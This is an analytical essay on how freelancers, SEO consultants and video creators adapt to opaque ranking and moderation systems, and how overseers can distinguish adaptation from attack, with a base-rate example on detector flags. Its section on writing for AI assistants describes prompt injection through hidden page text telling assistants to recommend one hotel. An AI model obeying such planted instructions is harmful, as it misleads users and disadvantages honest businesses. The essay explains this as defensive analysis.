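# How people work around unpredictable AI systems, and how overseers can tell adaptation from attack

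## Why people work around systems they cannot predict

Automated systems now decide a good deal about people's income, audience and access to services. Search engines rank websites, freelance marketplaces score workers, and AI companies screen what users ask their chatbots. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the rules, or the reasons for a decision, are hidden from the people being judged. People who depend on an opaque system often look for a workaround, a change in behaviour meant to get an acceptable result that the system would otherwise deny them. Fraudsters look for ways around the same systems. The overseer (whoever runs or supervises the system and decides what to do about suspected abuse) usually relies on detectors, software that flags behaviour as fraud, spam, manipulation or misuse. Detectors that catch fraudsters' evasion also tend to flag honest people's workarounds.

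In an invented case, a translator earns most of her living on a freelance marketplace. After a job that the client praised, her score drops, and the site gives no reason. Other translators on a forum tell her that a contract counts as a single rating, however many months it runs. So she and a regular client agree to close their contract at the end of each month and open a new one. The work, the price and the marketplace's commission stay the same. But a run of short contracts between the same two accounts, each ending in five stars, looks like bought reviews, and the marketplace's fraud software freezes her account.

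Freelancers do split projects into several contracts, and some do report frozen accounts, but the link between the two in this example is invented. Hatim Rahman, a management scholar at Northwestern University, and Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton business school found freelancers asking clients they trusted to spread one project over several contracts, so they could collect several high ratings. Northwestern's business school describes their research in Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022). In the Freelancers Union's *Freelance Platforms* (2026), members complain of frozen accounts, withheld payments and unexplained ranking changes.

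The forum gave the translator a folk theory, an informal belief about how a system works that users form from experience and from talking with each other. Folk theories can be wrong, and this one would be wrong on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces. Upwork tells freelancers that every 90 days with payment adds the weight of an extra job to a contract, up to a weight of eight. If the translator's marketplace had published a rule like that, she would have had no reason to change her contracts.

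People also form folk theories from detectors' mistakes. In November 2026 Google suspended the account of a developer who had been trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that other developers then began to ask whether it was safe to use Google's AI models on their main accounts. Google replied that its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that AI use was not the cause. The developer was a false positive, a harmless person whom a detector flags. The other developers' theory that using AI could lead to a ban was reasonable given what they could see but, if Google is right, mistaken. Opening a second account for AI work would have been a sensible precaution for anyone who believed that theory, but people who expect a ban because they deserve one also open second accounts.

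### How a visible score becomes a hidden one

The best evidence on how people and platforms get into this position comes from *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman's study of a single freelance platform. Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. When he joined, the scoring was fairly transparent. According to Gaskell's summary of the study, *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, clients scored each project, and higher-value projects counted for more.

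In an interview for Thinkers50's *Decoding AI's Grip on the Workforce*, Rahman traces the visible score to eBay, which adopted five-star ratings in the 1990s to help buyers trust strangers selling items such as video cassettes. Labour platforms borrowed the stars, and people learned to game them. Gaming means changing what a system measures without changing what it ought to measure. Rahman's short account of his research for Marxist Sociology, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), gives crude examples, such as online sellers paying customers for praise and using fake accounts to post bad reviews of competitors' products. Ratings on the platform he studied were also easy to game, and nearly every worker ended up close to a perfect five.

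Five-star scores can also become common because clients lower their standards, so they don't prove that workers cheat. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the share of perfect scores on a large online labour market grew from 33% to 85% in six years. To learn whether the work had improved or clients had become more lenient, they compared public ratings with private ones, which the platform had collected for a while and shown neither to the worker nor to future clients. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the clients who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. Scores also rose among clients who called the work "terrible" in their written comments, from an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half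 of the rise in scores to clients lowering their standards.

They could also test why. After ten months the platform began to publish the private ratings in batches, so that workers could not normally tell which client had given which. This gave clients a reason to rate more generously if they did not want to damage a worker's prospects, but not if they feared only retaliation. The formerly private ratings began to climb at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. So a large part of what looks like gaming by workers is probably kindness by clients. This kindness reinforces itself, because the rarer a bad rating becomes, the more it hurts the worker and the less willing the next client is to give one.

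When every freelancer has a top score, scores don help a client choose between strangers. The platform replaced its visible formula with an opaque algorithm because it wanted scores that told freelancers apart. By Gaskell's account, far fewer freelancers held the highest scores afterwards, so in that sense it worked. The platform's reason was respectable, since honest freelancers lose work when a rival can buy stars, and stars are easier to buy when everyone knows the formula. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, Rahman guesses that platforms also favour secrecy because revealing less reduces their exposure to lawsuits. He thinks platforms were right to worry about manipulation but went too far.

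Freelancers whose income depends on the score still want to raise it after the platform hides the formula, but they can now learn how only by changing something and watching the score. Someone probing a fraud detector for its limits does the same. Overseers find the two hard to tell apart because both vary their behaviour for no visible business reason and repeat whatever seems to work. An overseer who takes the experiments for more gaming has a new reason to keep the rules hidden, and the cycle repeats. Rahman's evidence for the earlier steps is strong. This last step is more of an inference, although it follows the same logic that led platforms to hide their formulas.

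The cycle is not inevitable. Upwork announced in its *Job Success Score Update* (2023) that public feedback would count for more, so that freelancers could connect their score with what had happened on their jobs. Upwork now also shows each freelancer which contracts raised or lowered the score, and on which factor. The disclosure is incomplete. Freelancers see their current score but not its history, and a warning mark beside a contract can mean that the client's private feedback differed from the public feedback. If Filippas and colleagues are right that public feedback is the kind that clients inflate, giving it more weight also makes the score less informative, even though it is easier to understand.

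### How the freelancers reacted

After the change, when a project ended, some freelancers on Rahman's platform saw their score rise, some saw it fall although they could find nothing wrong with the project, and some saw no change. The platform offered no appeal and no further information. One highly rated worker compared the scoring to being graded in a class without knowing the criteria. Rahman was surprised that experience did not help, since people who do well in a system usually have some idea of how it works. Freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm could not confirm it, because the algorithm had since changed or seemed to treat someone else differently. In his earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman coined the phrase "superstitious reactivity" for the way people kept adjusting their conduct to the algorithm without ever learning whether the adjustments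 did anything.

Rahman calls this situation an invisible cage, in which a score governs people's work but they can't predict what it rewards or when that will change. He found that some freelancers experimented with ways to improve their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their choice depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen. According to Gaskell, successful freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen, and otherwise to limit their activity so as not to risk a good score.

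Some freelancers went further and tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside the platform, even though the platform could suspend their accounts for it. Rahman reports this of the freelancers with the most to lose, those who depended on the platform and had seen their scores drop. A measure the platform had introduced to make its market work better was driving some of its most committed users to trade elsewhere, and the platform earned nothing on that work.

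A study of this kind can show that a reaction exists and what prompts it, but not how common it is elsewhere. The proportions might be quite different on another platform with an appeals desk or a published formula. Hidden scoring is not unique to the site Rahman studied. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, cites several other studies in which workers could not see how platforms computed their scores.

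### Adaptation and attack

Whether the off-platform freelancers did anything wrong depends on what they wanted and whom it harmed. A workaround is an adaptation if the system's stated purpose allows its aim. A freelance marketplace exists to bring good workers and clients together, so a good translator who wants clients to find her wants something the marketplace is meant to provide. Behaviour is an attack if it is meant to get something the stated purpose forbids and it harms someone else. A seller who plants bad reviews on a competitor's page is clearly attacking, because the competitor loses sales and buyers lose information.

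Most of what Rahman and Cameron recorded is harder to classify. They studied a freelance platform and a ride-hailing platform, each spending several years as both worker and customer. Some freelancers asked a prospective client a question before taking a job, to judge from the reply whether the client tended to give low ratings. Few people would object to that. Others expected a bad rating and abandoned a job halfway, which left them unpaid and the client with unfinished work. Some offered a discount in return for a high rating. The freelancer pays for that and the client is happy, but the next client is misled by a bought rating, and an equally good freelancer who refuses to buy ratings drops down the list. The person offering the discount may be excellent at the job and only want more work, but this is still gaming because it raises the score without improving the work.

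Taking a client off the platform is the most awkward case. The freelancer wants to be paid for good work, which is what the platform advertises, but the platform loses its commission on a client it found. One can side with the platform and still notice that it had lowered the freelancer's score without a reason and refused to hear an appeal.

These definitions have two weak points. First, overseers write the statement of purpose themselves, and a company could word its own so broadly that any departure from the expected path counts as forbidden. Asking who else is worse off helps a little, because inventing a victim is harder than broadening a purpose. Second, logs don't record people's aims. A detector works from contracts, times and ratings, and these may be the same for the translator and the review-buyer. This tempts overseers to assume that anyone who tried to get round the system probably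 had something to hide.

### How little a second attempt proves

An example with invented numbers shows how weak that inference can be. Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, each from a different person, and 100 of them are hostile. The base rate, the share of all requests that are hostile, is one in 10,000. The service's detector catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Afterwards, 90% of the flagged attackers try another way, and so do 60% of the people flagged by mistake.

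| | Hostile | Harmless | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Flagged, then tried another way | about 86 | about 3,000 | 2.8% |

By most standards this is a good detector, but only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags are right, because a false-positive rate of half a percent produces about 5,000 false flags among nearly a million people. If someone is flagged and promptly tries again, the chance that they are hostile rises only from 1.9% to about 2.8%, though an overseer may feel that the second attempt settles the matter.

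A second attempt after a flag is only weak evidence of an attack. Before any flag, the odds that a request is hostile are 1 to 9,999. An attacker is 190 times as likely as a harmless person to set off the detector (95% against 0.5%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 53. An attacker is only one and a half times as likely to try again (90% against 60%), so a second attempt raises the odds to just 1 to 35 or so. Most people try again when a machine turns them down for no reason they can see, and the detector flags about 5,000 harmless people but only 95 attackers. As a result, about 97% of the evasion in this example comes from people who would have had nothing to evade if the detector had not wrongly flagged them.

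Longer persistence is stronger evidence of hostility, but the evidence builds slowly. If each further refusal led a tenth of the remaining attackers and two-fifths of the remaining harmless people to give up, a person still trying would be as likely to be hostile as not after nine more attempts. By then, about two-thirds of the 95 flagged attackers would also have given up.

The result depends on the assumed numbers, which an overseer could fairly dispute. If fewer than about 1.7% of wrongly flagged people tried again, a second attempt would be more likely to come from an attacker than from anyone else. That could happen where harmless users have an easy alternative, such as a person to ask. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to a tenth of its assumed value would raise the hostile share among those who try again to about 22%. The base rate matters most. On a service where one request in a hundred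 is hostile, about 66% of the same detector's flags would be correct, rising to 74% among flagged users who tried again. An overseer of a site full of spam can therefore reasonably treat evasion as a bad sign, but it would be a mistake to carry that habit over to a service where attackers are rare.

Even a 1.9% chance can justify some response if the possible harm is great enough, but it matters a lot which response the flag triggers. A harmless person can answer a request for more information in a few minutes. An accusation can do far more harm. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes an Instagram user named Ryan who lost his account for two months over a false accusation of child sexual exploitation. Meta, Instagram's owner, restored the account with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

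Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real system because companies usually don't release the figures it requires. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a software fault may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform, but the share of bans that were wrong can't be calculated without the number of correct ones. A Meta spokesman told reporters that the company's new AI tools for moderation find 10% more violations than its human reviewers do, with 13% fewer errors (The Next Web, 2026). Both figures may well be accurate, but they don't show what share of Meta's bans are wrong.

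## Search optimisers and the line between good and bad optimisation

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means getting a website to appear higher in search results. Shops, newspapers and political campaigns hire consultants for it because people rarely look far down a list of results. Most of the work concerns Google, which has about 90% of the search market in the European Union, according to Schultheiß's *Becoming visible with limited resources*. Schultheiß also cites a 2023 survey in 28 countries, in which 63% of people trusted search engines for news and general information, compared with 59% for traditional media.

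To rank pages, a search engine copies them into an index and scores each one against the words someone typed. Any site owner can fill a page with the right words, so Google's original method, PageRank, also counted links, on the idea that people link to pages they find useful. Each page passes an equal share of its score to every page it links to. Suppose a respected page has a score of 10 and five links, while an obscure page has a score of 1 and a hundred links. Leaving aside a fixed discount, the respected page gives 2 points to each page it links to and the obscure one gives a hundredth of a point, so a link from the respected page is worth 200 times as much. Google has since added many other signals, such as what searchers click on and how fresh a site is.

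Google keeps the weights secret and often changes them. *Algorithmically recognizable* (Gillespie, 2017) cites a count of 92 major updates between 2000 and October 2012, and an estimate of 500 to 600 smaller changes a year. Consultants therefore rely on folk theories and trial and error, much as the freelancers in Rahman's study did. One advantage they have over the freelancers is that Google publishes long rules on what it regards as spam.

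### How consultants work with vague rules

In December 2010, the American department store J.C. Penney came first in Google searches for tablecloths, dresses and even Samsonite carry-on luggage, as *Gaming the System* (Chartier, 2017) recounts. In 2011, The New York Times revealed that irrelevant pages were linking to the store's site and that Google's software had counted these links as signs of relevance. Google then lowered the store's ranking substantially, which cut its traffic.

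This was gaming, because the links raised the store's score without making it a better place to buy luggage. Competitors presumably lost holiday sales, but searchers weren't necessarily badly served, since J.C. Penney did sell tablecloths.

Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University used the affair to ask what people mean when they accuse someone of gaming a system. For his 2019 ethnography, he spent time among SEO consultants in the United Kingdom. They had a strong incentive to fit their clients' sites to Google's measures, but if they went too far, Google might treat the result as manipulation and penalise the client. The boundary between good and bad optimisation also kept shifting. Ziewitz calls the consultants' efforts to stay on the right side of it "ethical work". He argues that the search engine's operators create the moral ambiguity and then leave the consultants to deal with it. In *Rethinking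 Gaming*, her summary of the study, Kozlowska (2021) says he wants designers and policymakers to stop sorting users into good and bad and to treat this work as a normal part of living with a ranking system.

Google's current rules support his view to a fair extent. Google forbids "excessive" link exchanges without saying how many are excessive. It also forbids lists of phone numbers "without substantial added value", which leaves "substantial" to someone's judgment. Sending a person a free product in return for a review with a link counts as link spam too, though many marketing departments do this routinely. Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable where paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a large retailer, though Google's published rules make no allowance for size.

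Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. If Google announced that eleven exchanged links were too many, consultants would sell packages of ten. But Google could still bear more of the consequences of a wrong guess, which now fall almost entirely on the client whose site drops in the rankings and the consultant who advised it. *Algorithmic Labor As a Game* (Ivanova, 2025) describes SEO specialists as workers whom businesses hold responsible for visibility in a market that Google owns and the specialists cannot predict.

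A search engine's rules are a sensible guide to avoiding penalties but a weak guide to ethics, because a consultant can break Google's rules without deceiving anyone, and can mislead customers in ways that no search engine forbids. Search Engine Journal's *Disclaimers from the edge of the ethical rabbit hole* takes roughly the view that ethics for a consultant consists entirely of following these rules, and points out that two search engines can have conflicting rules while a business has only one website.

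Consultants also have an interest in describing their trade as a grey area, and an ethnographer working among them will often hear it described that way. But Ziewitz does not romanticise them, and in a later conference paper, *Interrupting Platforms*, calls them uninvited guests who have helped both to maintain Google Search and to subvert it. A consultant who persuades a client to write clear page titles makes Google's job easier, but the same consultant may also buy links.

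### Real enthusiasm that looks like manipulation

The links in Gillespie's case came from people who meant them, whereas the links to J.C. Penney didn't reflect what people thought of its luggage. In 2003 Rick Santorum, then a US senator, equated homosexuality with adultery, polygamy and incest in an interview. Dan Savage, a sex columnist, invited readers to give the senator's surname a new meaning. Readers sent in more than 3,000 suggestions and voted for a crude sexual one. Savage put the definition on a website. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to it, and it became Google's top result for "Santorum". It stayed there, above the senator's own site, until 2012.

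Savage used some of the optimiser's methods. He put the senator's name in tags that search engines read but visitors don't see, and supporters used the name as the text of their links, which Google took as a sign of what the page was about. News coverage then helped a great deal, because every report on the site's high ranking prompted more people to search for it and click, giving Google further evidence that it was relevant. Santorum's side was optimising too. NPR's *How Do You Solve A Google Problem Like Rick Santorum's?* describes a digital strategist who joined his presidential campaign in February 2011 with search optimisation as one of his main duties.

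Gillespie argues that search engines look for signs of interest that people didn't produce for the search engine. Once those signs bring visibility, everyone who wants visibility has a reason to produce them. Some links come from strangers who happen to find a page and like it, but many come from friends the writer emailed, customers a company asked to post, or supporters a campaign organised. Creators who arrange to like each other's posts also fall somewhere on this scale from spontaneous to organised. Gillespie concludes that the usual distinction between genuine activity and gaming is false, and elsewhere calls it "arbitrary but conventional".

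That conclusion is too strong. Even if there are many intermediate cases, a network of sites that exists only to produce links is very different from a reader's recommendation. Gillespie himself says that Google has an important job in telling link spam from political organising, which would make little sense if the two did not differ. His case does, however, undermine the test of asking whether people would have made the same links if Google ignored links. Savage's supporters were sincere, but they might well fail this test because they were also deliberately trying to influence the ranking. Much of the joke was that the site came first on Google, and people searched for it in order to see it there.

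Sincerity also doesn't settle whether the campaign was an adaptation or an attack. Someone looking for the senator's voting record had to get past an obscene parody, and the campaign obviously harmed the senator. The white supremacist group Stormfront ran a site about Martin Luther King Jr. that was Google's top result for his name for years, and Gillespie notes an uncomfortable similarity between its tactics and the campaign's. Google's head of communications, however, defended the Savage result by arguing that people who clicked on it or linked to it were indicating that it was the best answer to their question. It probably was for those who had heard of the joke. Conversely, bought links are false signals, but they can lead searchers to a perfectly good plumber.

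In 2011 Santorum asked Google to remove the site, and Google refused. In late February 2012 the site fell off the first page of Google's results. At first it kept its place on Bing and Yahoo, which points to a change at Google. A Google representative told the search journalist Danny Sullivan that the cause was an update to SafeSearch, the company's filter for adult content. But an Urban Dictionary entry with an identical definition had taken first place. Another commentator credited a new method of recognising official pages, and Gillespie suggests a third possible cause, Google's continuing updates against low-quality sites. Google had bundled 40 changes into that month's release. Gillespie thinks it unlikely that Google singled Savage out, and accepts that its own engineers may not have known what happened.

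So Savage could not tell whether Google's software had classed his site as pornography, as a false official page or as spam. Each classification would need a different remedy, and a site owner, like Rahman's freelancers, could find the right one only by experiment.

### Why Google's rules refer to intent

Google defines spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Many of its rules depend on why the site owner did something, since the same technique can be used honestly or dishonestly.

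| Practice | What makes it spam, in Google's words | What Google permits |
|---|---|---|
| Showing Google and visitors different content | "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users" | A paywall, if Google can read the full article |
| Text that visitors cannot easily see | "solely to manipulate search engines" | Text for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people |
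| Creating or buying links | "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings" | Paid links with a label that tells Google not to count them as endorsements |
| Sending visitors to another address | "intended to deceive either the users or search engines" | Redirects after a site has moved |

Google has a good case for strictness. Only one page can come first, so every page that climbs on false signals pushes an honest one down, and the owner of the honest page may be too small to hire a consultant. Like Rahman's freelance platform, Google also has a reason for some secrecy, since a score is easier to fake when everyone knows the formula. It reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, including practices it hasn't listed, because spammers could use a complete list of forbidden techniques to work out which ones were still allowed.

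Updates aimed at bad sites can also hurt honest ones. A 2011 update called Panda, aimed at shallow and low-quality sites, affected nearly 12% of search results. Google said of a significant update that year that it could not make a major improvement without some sites dropping in the rankings. That is true, but a bad update would also make some sites drop. Gillespie notes that businesses can go bankrupt when Google changes its algorithm.

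Rules about intent have a further difficulty, because a page and its links, like a marketplace's logs, don't record anyone's aims. (Mathematical models of gaming try to avoid the problem by asking whether a change also improved what the score stands for.)

Google handles paid links better than most of the other practices because it rarely has to guess the buyer's motive. It accepts that people buy links for advertising and sponsorship, and asks only that they label them. A label doesn't hurt a company that wants a popular blog's readers to visit its shop, but it removes the reason to buy a link only for ranking, because Google ignores labelled links when it ranks pages. This separates the two kinds of buyer only if they know about the label. A village bakery that sponsors a football club's website may never have heard of it, so a missing label alone doesn't show that a buyer is cheating.

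### Publishers and the site reputation policy

The hardest current dispute over Google's spam rules is about what the search industry calls parasite SEO, in which one business uses another site's reputation to get its own page ranked. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on the same domain. This lets a good newspaper's latest article rank well before anyone has linked to it, but it also makes space on a trusted site valuable to outsiders. In one of Google's examples, a medical site hosts another company's poor-quality advertising page about the "best casinos", and the page ranks well because of the reputation the site earned with its medical articles.

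Google introduced a policy against it in March 2024 and widened the policy that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). A human reviewer could impose a "manual action", which demoted the offending part of the site. Publishers objected that Google was punishing ordinary business. News organisations have long earned money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which pay a commission when a reader buys the product. A manual action could remove such a section from search results almost overnight.

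The early wording gave them grounds for complaint. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its spam policies document* quotes a definition under which a host site counted as closely involved in content if it produced unique material itself, for example through its own staff or freelancers. That seems to exclude a newspaper that runs its coupon page with a specialist company, even if its editors supervise the page carefully.

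A publisher who tried to fix a violation could also get into deeper trouble. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warned that moving penalised content elsewhere on the same site might look like an attempt to circumvent the policy and could lead to broader action. The warning was reasonable, because a casino page moved to a new folder still benefits from the site's reputation. But an editor who believed that the coupons had simply been in the wrong section might well have moved them in good faith. Google's general rule on circumvention now refers to owners who move content intending to keep breaking its policies, which is fairer to such an editor but requires the reviewer to work out the intention.

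In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restrains the largest technology companies. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites. Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the Commission would make sure that news publishers were not losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for demoting media publishers’ content in search results*. Companies that breach the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 Google was offering to change the policy to avoid a fine, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation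 Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026).

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the changes two days before they took effect on 30 August. Manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the disputed section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google still demotes the section elsewhere. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the same page can therefore rank in Berlin but disappear from results in Boston.

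Rijo observes that a demotion pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation only removes the advantage it gets from its host. Separation looks like the better response to doubtful cases, because it removes the borrowed reputation in dispute without anyone having to decide whether the publisher meant to cheat. A useful coupon page can still earn its own ranking, and a casino has less reason to rent space from a medical site. But Google says that a separated section does not lose the main site's ranking signals at once, so a spammer who moves quickly may still profit. Since Google now treats the same pages differently on either side of a border, researchers could compare the results to find out how much the penalties were achieving.

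Google also rewrote its guidance for reviewers worldwide. Reviewers now consider whether a section matches the host site in design and quality, whether someone takes responsibility for it as author, and whether near-identical copies appear on other sites. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a publisher and a specialist partner run a coupon section that readers can reach from the home page, with a clear commercial notice and a contact for complaints. Google would probably leave this section alone. In another, a business publication hosts an anonymous article that was copied from a marketplace, links to sellers of CBD oil, and can't be reached from the publication's menus. Google would probably act against this article outside Europe.

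These factors are an improvement because they depend more on what readers can see than on who employs the writer. A determined spammer can imitate them by copying the typography and inventing a byline. Some of this imitation would help readers, since a casino page is less deceptive when it has a clear commercial notice and a working complaints address.

Google and the Commission describe the outcome differently. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy", which he said had unfairly penalised publishers. Google says it has changed only its enforcement and clarified its criteria. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* quotes a Google spokesperson saying that European users were "no less frustrated by parasite SEO" than others. "Repeal"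 is an exaggeration, since human reviewers still apply the policy everywhere and Google still notifies the sites they find in breach. But the penalty that publishers complained about is gone for European searchers. In August the Commission announced neither a fine nor a formal end to the case, and said it would monitor whether the new arrangement complied with the law.

Publishers have also gained some formal ways to challenge Google's decisions. Any site can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation. Google has promised to answer sites in Europe quickly and explain its decisions more fully.

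### Writing for AI assistants

SEO consultants now also work on what chatbots tell people, as Ziewitz notes. A search engine gives people a list to choose from, but an AI assistant often combines several pages into a single answer, so a business missing from that answer may get no visits. Google has extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists this change among the previous month's news, along with a warning from Google against manipulating mentions for AI and a guide to optimising for generative AI. Google evidently regards some optimisation for AI answers as legitimate.

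Suppose a small hotel rewrites its website so that its parking price, distance from the station and dog policy appear under clear headings near the top. AI assistants now answer travellers' questions about the hotel correctly. The owner made the change with the assistants in mind, but the facts are true and guests can read them too. A rival hotel adds a sentence in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant that reads the page to recommend the rival above all others. Travellers can't see this sentence and would object to it if they could.

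The rival is relying on a language model's failure to reliably separate information it should use from instructions it should ignore. An assistant that searches the web receives the text of each page together with the user's question, so it may follow instructions planted in a page. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. The J.C. Penney links gave Google's software false evidence, which it weighed in the usual way, whereas a planted instruction is an attempt to bypass the weighing. This is an attack because the rival wants a recommendation that goes against the assistant's purpose, at the expense of the traveller and the other hotel.

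Text that most visitors can't see may be legitimate. Google permits hidden descriptions of photographs for blind visitors, for example. Visible text can also mislead, as when a hotel publishes its own list of the ten best hotels in town and puts itself first, or pays people to praise it on forums as if they were guests. In most cases it helps to ask whether the text tells the assistant something true about the business or tells it what to conclude, and whether the owner would be content for customers to read it. The hotel's list does badly on the first question, and the paid praise does badly on the second if customers can also see that the hotel paid for it.

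Even a detector that looks only for hidden instructions will catch some people with a legitimate complaint. A restaurant owner might find that an assistant keeps telling people the restaurant has closed. The owner updates the opening hours on the page, but that doesn't help, so they hide a line telling AI systems to report that the restaurant is open. The owner wants the assistant to answer accurately, which is its purpose, and no one is worse off. This is an adaptation by the definitions used here, although it might well break Google's rule against hidden text. The owner would do better to put "We are open" at the top of the page, where customers and overseers can also check it.

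## Creators who alter words to avoid moderation

Video creators often use algospeak, altered words meant to be understood by people but missed by software. They write "seggs" for sex, "unalive" for kill or "panini" for pandemic, because they believe a platform will remove a video, or show it to fewer people, if it contains the ordinary word. This belief is a folk theory. In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a YouTube spokesman says the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also call the idea a myth.

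Unlike most codes, algospeak is meant to exclude machines rather than people, as Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, so its users can't stray too far from the original word without losing their audience. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News that TikTok had removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man", but found that many viewers didn't know whom he meant.

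### What creators said about their reasons

Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug asked creators about altering words in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). They collected 70 altered words, searched TikTok for them in June 2022, and wrote to 198 creators who had used them. The 19 who agreed to an interview had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and their subjects included sex education, autism, LGBTQ+ life, race, books and pole dancing.

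Many of the creators interviewed had seen TikTok restrict videos that they thought broke no rule, so they changed words by trial and error until their videos stayed up. A creator who teaches about sexual assault wrote "harassment" in a video, and TikTok took the video down for harassment. The creator's videos stayed up when the word was partly censored. TikTok removed a sex educator's diagram of a vulva, while the educator saw hate speech stay online. Interviewees thought TikTok also wrongly restricted videos that mentioned lesbians, race, suicide or abortion. Steen and colleagues sort the complaints into four kinds: that the software ignored context, acted at random, missed real violations, and was biased against marginalised groups.

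The creators still wanted people to find their videos. Most thought TikTok mainly checked written text, so some said the ordinary word aloud and altered it only in captions, on-screen text and hashtags. Because they also borrowed altered words from other creators, many viewers already knew the words and could search for them. Steen and colleagues found their interviewees by searching for such words.

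It is much less clear whether the alterations worked. One creator thought they were 90% effective. The same creator believed that TikTok had shadowbanned (reduced the visibility of without saying so) a video on LGBTQ+ issues ten times before an eleventh attempt, with many altered words, got through. But nobody posted matching videos with the ordinary words, so a video that survived with an altered word might have survived without it. Some of these habits may be what Rahman calls "superstitious reactivity". One interviewee, who spoke openly about abortion rights, was surprised that other people bothered to disguise the word.

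Steen and colleagues chose people who used algospeak and left out videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so their study is good evidence that people with harmless aims alter words, but it can't show what share of altered words is harmless. Some interviewees labelled their own bodies as fake so that the software would not mistake ordinary skin for nudity. Steen and colleagues treat this as clarification, which seems generous. The videos may well have been within the rules, but the label was false, and someone posting real nudity would have good reason to use it too.

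### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

Interviews with 19 people can't show how common the practice is. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (2026), Andy Zhao counted altered words in 200,913 Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot over clips from it. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of these were also on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers there, so the creators probably had Douyin's rules in mind more than YouTube's.

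Film recaps suit this kind of study because they are full of crimes and deaths, and because creators typically alter the captions but leave the narration unchanged. Zhao used software to extract the captions from the video, then used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify words that looked altered and suggest the originals. Zhao checked every entry by hand, going back to the full caption or the video where a suggestion was doubtful. The resulting dictionary contains 2,067 altered terms and covers only one technique, replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters. In one caption, for example, *jingling* ("elf") appears as its first character followed by the letter L. Zhao did not count emoji, code words or omissions, so the results are a minimum.

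About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. The table gives Zhao's counts for eight of the fifteen topics.

| Topic | Times altered | Times written normally | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
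| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |

Creators wrote words about killing normally about 17 times for every time they altered one. Across all fifteen topics, they altered words in the dictionary only about 2.7% of the time, even though it contains only words that somebody had thought worth disguising. If these words reliably got videos penalised, creators would probably alter them far more consistently. Channels differed widely, however, and about 30% altered such words more than a tenth of the time.

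The oddest altered words are the superlatives "first" and "most", which creators changed more than 10,000 times. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin enforces this against merchants. Creators seem to have applied the same rule to stories, even though a narrator who says that a character was the first to escape isn't advertising anything.

Zhao expected creators to be more cautious when they had money at stake, so he or she looked at the 498 videos in which the creator read out an advertisement. Creators altered superlatives more often in these videos (3.0%) than in other videos the same channels posted on the same day (2.2%). But they altered words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%), and their overall alteration rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in videos without advertisements. Zhao can't fully explain the drop. Creators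 may pay attention to a clear rule where they know of one and guess about everything else.

### What creators believe and what platforms do

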